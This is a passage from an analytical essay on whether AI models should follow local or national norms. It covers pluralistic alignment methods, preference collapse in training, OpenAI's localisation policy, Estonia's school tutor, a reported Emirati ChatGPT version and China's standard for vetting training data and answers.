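Respect and self-determination are another reason to follow local judgement. A foreign company that overrules a country's manners treats its own as the standard, although the people of that country have to live with the result. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the argument that people would be better off with a say in an AI system's norms, since they would be unlikely to disadvantage themselves. Defenders of this argument still have to show that people would do better this way than if experts decided.

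People who think a model should follow local judgement sometimes appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of judging correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers that chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. People who share a prejudice also do not judge independently, so a large majority may be weaker evidence than it looks.

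Letting people help set a model's rules is different from making the model repeat local opinion. People could vote for a chatbot that challenges them, or for one that protects a minority most of them dislike. Self-determination also gives a majority more authority over its own table manners than over how others may speak about a minority.

In *Justice After Identity* (2026), Neuman raises the objection about minorities, arguing that strong popular support would not make a discriminatory policy just. Preferences can also be misinformed, or adapted to oppressive conditions. Neuman therefore treats them as evidence about what a model should do, but not as the final standard.

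A developer who rejects local judgement is still not neutral, however. Neuman also notes that constant appeals to rights, inclusion and tolerance in a model's answers may reflect the professional norms of modern universities and technology companies. Those norms may be right, but a developer who imposes them has to give reasons for them, as a defender of local norms would.

A narrower version of premise 3 is easier to defend. A model should usually follow local judgement about manners and customs, where the people who hold a norm also live with its effects. Where a norm harms people who had little part in making it, local opinion should count as evidence, but other reasons can outweigh it. People will disagree about how to classify some norms. Believers, for instance, may see blasphemy as a matter of manners, while others see it as a matter of freedom.

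### A country divided 60 to 40

Even the narrower premise assumes that a country has a single judgement to follow. Suppose 60% of its people think a guest may praise a meal he disliked, and 40% think he should not. A user about to go out to dinner asks a model whether praising a meal she dislikes would be all right.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, describes three ways for a model to represent more than one view. Overton pluralism means presenting all reasonable answers, steerable pluralism means adopting a particular perspective on request, and distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population would. The table compares them with a plain majority answer, assuming that users are a random sample of the country and that the model has no other information about them.

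| Method | What the model answers | Users whose own view it endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | "Yes, that is fine," every time | 60% |
| Both views (Overton) | Many people approve, but many others do not | None, though it mentions everyone's view |
| Fitted to the user (steerable) | The view it expects this user to hold | 60% |
| In proportion (distributional) | "Yes" in 60% of conversations, "no" in 40% | 52% |

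The majority answer is simple and stable, but 40% of the population never see their view. Training can produce it even when nobody intends to silence the minority. Suppose that raters compare an approving answer with a disapproving one, and 60% prefer the approving one. In the scoring formula that developers commonly use for preference data, σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so the approving answer leads by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Many developers then train the model to favour high scores, with a setting β that limits how far it may move from its original behaviour. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the fully trained model approves with probability

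σ(0.41 / β).

This is 60% if β is 1, 69% if β is 0.5 and 98% if β is 0.1. A modest majority among raters can therefore become near-unanimity in the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this preference collapse. Recruiting more varied raters does not by itself prevent it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that a process that consults many people can still produce a single compromise answer.

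Presenting both views avoids this and gives the user something to think about. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Both views about the dinner qualify. But a reply that only lists the two views would look the same if the country were divided 95 to 5, so it could make them seem equally well supported. The researchers suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that models struggled to do this.

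Models may also give too little weight to the smaller group's views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by models systematically underrepresent minority views. Some tasks also allow only one answer. For example, a filter must either publish a comment or block it.

Sorensen and colleagues also define a correct answer as one that can be conclusively verified or that an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. The second criterion substitutes agreement for truth, which conflicts with the standard in *Truthful AI*. A developer can avoid the conflict by using the method only for questions that evidence does not settle.

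Steering works well if users state their own view or describe the host, but the country alone is a poor guide. A model that knows only where the user lives can at best guess the majority view. Knowing more about the user, such as their age, helps somewhat. Suppose that half the population is older and 80% of them approve of a practice, while only 40% of the younger half do. A model that told older users "yes" and younger users "no" would agree with 70% of users, but it would misjudge one in five older people and two in five younger ones because of their age. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by such broad attributes risks stereotyping.

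Steering a model by country can also conflict with steering it by individual user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places both under steerable pluralism, but they would give a user in the 40% opposite answers. If the aim is to respect the user, the user's stated view should count for more than the national average.

Sampling in proportion is the least suitable method for advice. If 60% of people approve of something and 40% don't, a sampled answer matches a random user's view with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, compared with 60% for always giving the majority answer. A user who asked twice would get contradictory answers 48% of the time. The method is useful for simulating a survey, where 1,000 answers should include about 600 approvals. Sorensen and colleagues point out that sampling this way repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold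 them.

The choice becomes more serious if the statement is an insulting name for an ethnic minority. Suppose again that 60% of the country accept the word, but almost everyone in the minority, a tenth of the population, rejects it. A model that gave the majority answer would approve the insult every time, and one that used proportional sampling would approve it in 60% of conversations. A steered model would approve it for anyone who already used it, and a model that presented both views would treat the insult as one reasonable option among others.

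Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude some answers as unreasonable and to refuse some kinds of steering. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) likewise holds that a model should not voice or act on every preference people express. Developers cannot use the 60/40 split to decide what to exclude, because it is the same for the insult and the compliment. They have to consider who bears the harm and whether those people had any real influence on the norm.

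For the dinner guest, the model can describe both views, say which is more common and ask what the host is like. For the insult, it can decline to use the word while accurately reporting that most people in the country accept it.

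## What companies and governments let vary by country

A company that offers one chatbot worldwide has to decide which answers may differ between countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the rules for ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that most countries cannot build a leading model themselves and would do better to adapt an existing one. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, it offers to help governments adapt its models to local languages, laws and norms.

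### What OpenAI lets countries change

Under OpenAI's policy, localisation may change a model's language or tone, but not the "substance or balance of facts". If a law forces the company to leave something out of an answer, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything added.

These two rules can conflict. Suppose an accurate answer about a minister contains ten facts, and a law forbids publishing the four unfavourable ones. The remaining six are true, but they make the minister look better than the full answer would. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, puts the law first. It says localisation in consumer products may not override its more important principles, except for "legal compliance". The user can then tell only from the notice that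 the answer has become one-sided.

Some of OpenAI's rules apply to every use of its models, while others apply only to products it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT.

| Rule | OpenAI's consumer products | Products run by other developers or organisations |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms, such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| No targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, and no eroding of participation in civic life | Required | Required |
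| Protection of users' privacy | Required | Required |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety information | Required | Encouraged |
| No localisation that overrides the objectivity rule | Required, except to obey the law | Encouraged |
| Disclosure of what the law has changed | Required | Encouraged |

OpenAI defends the looser rules for organisations partly by saying that anyone can use consumer ChatGPT instead. But a user who doesn't know that an organisation has changed the model has no reason to look elsewhere. In one example in the Model Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and it says no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but generally allows such instructions.

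The objectivity rule leaves some room for local norms. On most moral questions, the model should describe laws, customs and cultural perspectives without taking sides. If asked about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, it should explain why communities value it and mention the criticism of its rulings, but not suggest replacing it with modern courts. However, the model should call slavery and genocide wrong regardless of local opinion.

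OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a promise never to use system messages, the standing instructions that the company gives its models, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own consumer products. The February policy is broader because it limits localisation by any method, including training. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes, so a promise in the document does not guarantee any particular answer.

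### A tutor for Estonian schools

OpenAI's policy cites a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students as an example of localisation already under way. It is part of AI Leap, a national programme launched in 2025. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the programme combines a learning app with teacher training and a study of the results. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the app from ChatGPT.

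Estonia rejected the standard education version of ChatGPT for its high school programme and chose an app meant to ask questions that help students work out answers for themselves, according to Education Futures, a podcast that interviewed the programme's lead scientist. Ordinary ChatGPT will write an essay about Greek gods if a student asks for one. The programme also uses a version of Google's Gemini, and gives nearly 20,000 students in the 10th and 11th grades access to such chatbots, according to ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*.

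In Estonia, localisation seems to rely at least partly on prompts. OpenAI's education newsletter *The Future Starts in This Room* describes prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the Estonian Language Institute helps to improve the models' language and cultural accuracy. Estonian has only about a million speakers, so a foreign company has little commercial reason to do this work alone.

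None of these descriptions mentions changes to political or historical claims, but using the local curriculum could affect which facts a student hears first. For example, Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russian officials reject the word "occupation". A tutor that followed the Estonian account would not break the objectivity rule if the evidence supported that account. But the school app is probably an organisational product, in which case OpenAI only encourages Estonia to follow the rule.

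The first user ratings were mediocre. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's education report from November 2026, gives an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 people. The share who would discourage others from using the app exceeded the share who would recommend it by 27.5 percentage points. OpenAI cautions that neither use nor satisfaction is evidence of learning, and its report does not include results on what students learned. The ratings also do not measure how well the app fits Estonian culture. Eurydice, a European education information network, reported in November that Estonia is nevertheless expanding the programme across general and vocational schools.

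### The reported version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported a more political kind of localisation, in which OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

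OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that the company was designing the version for use by the Emirati government. Unnamed people familiar with the work said that it would suit the country's political outlook and restrictions on speech as well as its language. One person who had worked on the project, also unnamed, said that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This does not show that OpenAI agreed to do so, and the partners were still working out the details.

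Albergotti also reported that ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits content and to tell users when a restriction applied. In a country that banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, for instance, someone who asked about gay rights might see a message saying that the request broke the law.

OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed there on 2 November 2026. Under one, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Each assessment cites the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. Two others concern investment and energy. In the fourth, OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, agreed to provide OpenAI's models to government,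 businesses and schools in the UAE for five years.

*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a senior official said the partnership began in early 2026. Abu Dhabi wants its government to be the world's first "AI-native" one, but according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026), the initiative so far consists of a single pilot, on food imports. The five-year agreement could be used to introduce a specialised chatbot, but the newspaper's account of the four deals does not mention one. By early December there seemed to be no public report that the Emirati version had launched or that the partners had dropped it.

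### Whether OpenAI's policy would allow it

The answer depends on the change and on the product.

| Reported change | In ordinary ChatGPT | In a version run by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency in the Emirati dialect | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaving out content that the law prohibits | Allowed, with a notice in each affected answer | Allowed, with a notice encouraged |
| Leaving out lawful content that the government dislikes | Not allowed if it changes the balance of facts | Probably allowed, unless it breaks a rule for all deployments |
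| Following the monarchy's political line | Not allowed | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because "use by the government" could mean several things. If civil servants use the chatbot to draft speeches, a political line may simply be part of their job, since a ministry can reasonably expect its press officers to present its policy. If the same chatbot answers residents' questions about that policy and hides every objection to it, this could count as large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI prohibits in all deployments. The principle sets no threshold for when one-sided information becomes manipulation. The product would also matter in schools, where students may have to use the version their school provides.

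The exception for legal compliance creates a further difficulty because a government can turn its political preferences into law, for example by banning criticism of its leaders. OpenAI's consumer rules would then allow ChatGPT to leave out the criticism as long as it told users it had done so, but not to claim on its own behalf that no criticism exists, because that would change the substance of the answer.

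The notice may be hard to provide if the change comes from training. A separate filter that blocks part of an answer can record this and produce a notice, but a model trained to favour one side may never write the missing part. Albergotti reports that OpenAI localises models by further training after the main stage, though it could add filters as well. To keep its promise in consumer ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to compare the local version's answers with the global version's and look for unexplained differences.

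### China's tests for training data

China regulates both the training data and the answers of AI models. Binding measures in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to use lawful sources of training data. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the details. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded TC260-003, a technical document that appeared in English as SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

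A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists it as a recommended standard, so it is not itself a law. But it supports the official registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
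| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
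| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers |

Developers elsewhere would also try to exclude much of this content, including terrorist propaganda, pornography and private data. The first group goes further because it can cover true statements that harm the national image or undermine social stability, which could include an accurate report of a protest. The rules also favour one side of disputed claims, since a page that calls Taiwan an independent country would probably count as separatist.

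Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, a company must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it must take another sample and reject the source if the share is above 5%. For example, if a company samples 1,000 pages from a news site and finds forbidden content on 60 of them (6%), it may not collect any of the site's pages, including sports reports and recipes. If it finds 40, it may use the site but must still filter out the forbidden content.

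The test's reliability depends on the sample size, which the requirement does not specify. If 4% of a site's pages contain forbidden content, a random sample of 100 pages will still exceed the limit about 21% of the time. A cautious company might avoid borderline sites.

Rejecting whole sources can also give state media more influence on the model. If a collection has 1,000 pages about a protest, 200 of them from state media, and the company rejects sites that supplied 600 of the other pages, the state media share rises from 20% to 50%. Training on scripted news made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, so this shift could plausibly affect a model's account of the protest. The standard calls for several sources in each language, and for a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign text if a company uses foreign data, but several sources can still take the same side.

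Companies must also test the finished model, and at least 90% of its sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. An appendix of reference methods describes three sets of test questions, which companies should update at least once a month.

| Set of questions | Minimum size | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| To check the content of answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others |
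| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions each |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions each |

Because of the third set, a company cannot meet the standard by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics or history. The model has to answer many of them without harming the national image, which encourages companies to have it give an acceptable version of events instead of refusing. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, a model asked for the story of Tiananmen Square breaks the rules if it praises the square's monuments and leaves out the 1989 massacre. That answer would probably meet the Chinese requirements.

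It is uncertain how strictly officials enforce these rules. CSET, the American research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that they can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. The rules are therefore better evidence of what the government wants than of what every Chinese model has learned.

### Who decides and what users can see

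| Service | Who decides what is acceptable | Whether users can see the changes | Whether factual claims change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | OpenAI, within local law | OpenAI promises a notice in each affected answer | Only through disclosed legal changes, if OpenAI keeps to its policy |
| Estonian school app | AI Leap, with OpenAI and university researchers | The partners describe the teaching method in public | No such change reported |
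| Emirati version, as reported | Apparently the government and G42, with OpenAI | Unknown | Probably, if it follows a political line |
| Public services in China | The state sets the categories and companies apply them | Users get general information about the service | Yes, including some true claims |

Companies have more discretion in China than the table may suggest. They decide which pages harm the national image, write the test questions and build the keyword lists, which should contain at least 10,000 entries and be updated every week. Companies probably remove more than the standard requires, because removing too little risks trouble with the authorities, while removing too much may only make the model slightly less useful.

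The Chinese standard requires providers to disclose a service's limitations and to summarise its models and algorithms. Its section on transparency does not require them to tell users which sources they rejected or what an answer leaves out. Even a model designed to disclose this information could not do so reliably, because it was not trained on the rejected pages. Users with access to a foreign model could find some of the gaps by comparing the two models' answers.

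OpenAI's staff have most of the power over how ordinary ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that people from many departments approve the final version. The company also uses public feedback, but no country's citizens can vote on the result. A government can reasonably object to this arrangement, even if its own alternative is worse.

### Local values and the government's values

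Governments have good reasons to want some control. Estonian students were already using chatbots for homework, and officials considered a ban impractical. A tutor that follows the national curriculum and makes students think is a sensible alternative, and the ministry answers to voters for what happens in schools. The UAE has long wanted models that handle Arabic well and reflect its culture, an aim many Arabic speakers could share. Democracies also restrict speech by law. Germany bans Holocaust denial, and companies operating there must comply.

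But a government that asks for "local values" may mean its own. Emirati citizens do not elect their rulers, and most of the country's residents are foreigners, so the monarchy's political line is poor evidence of what people there believe. If Semafor's source is right, the chatbot would present that line as the local view. In China, the standard's categories protect the state and the socialist system, but we cannot tell from an official text how many people would choose the same limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. A government's chatbot could therefore help create the local opinion it is supposed to reflect.

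The two motives often occur together. A government may sincerely want better Arabic and also want less criticism, and one contract can cover both, so it helps to judge each change separately. Changes to dialect, forms of address and school curricula mostly affect users who can tell whether the result suits them. When a government removes criticism of itself, it benefits, and users may never learn what they missed.

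Independent checks can show whether a localised model serves its users. In Estonia, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has analysed the risks of the school programme, including its dependence on technology partners, and AI Leap has published an overview. OpenAI itself recommends that governments commission evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. Governments that buy localised models should not be able to refuse evaluations either. Researchers could ask a cross-section of residents, anonymously and without official supervision, to compare answers from the local and global models. Where people are afraid to criticise the government, however, they may say only what they think is safe, even in an anonymous survey.
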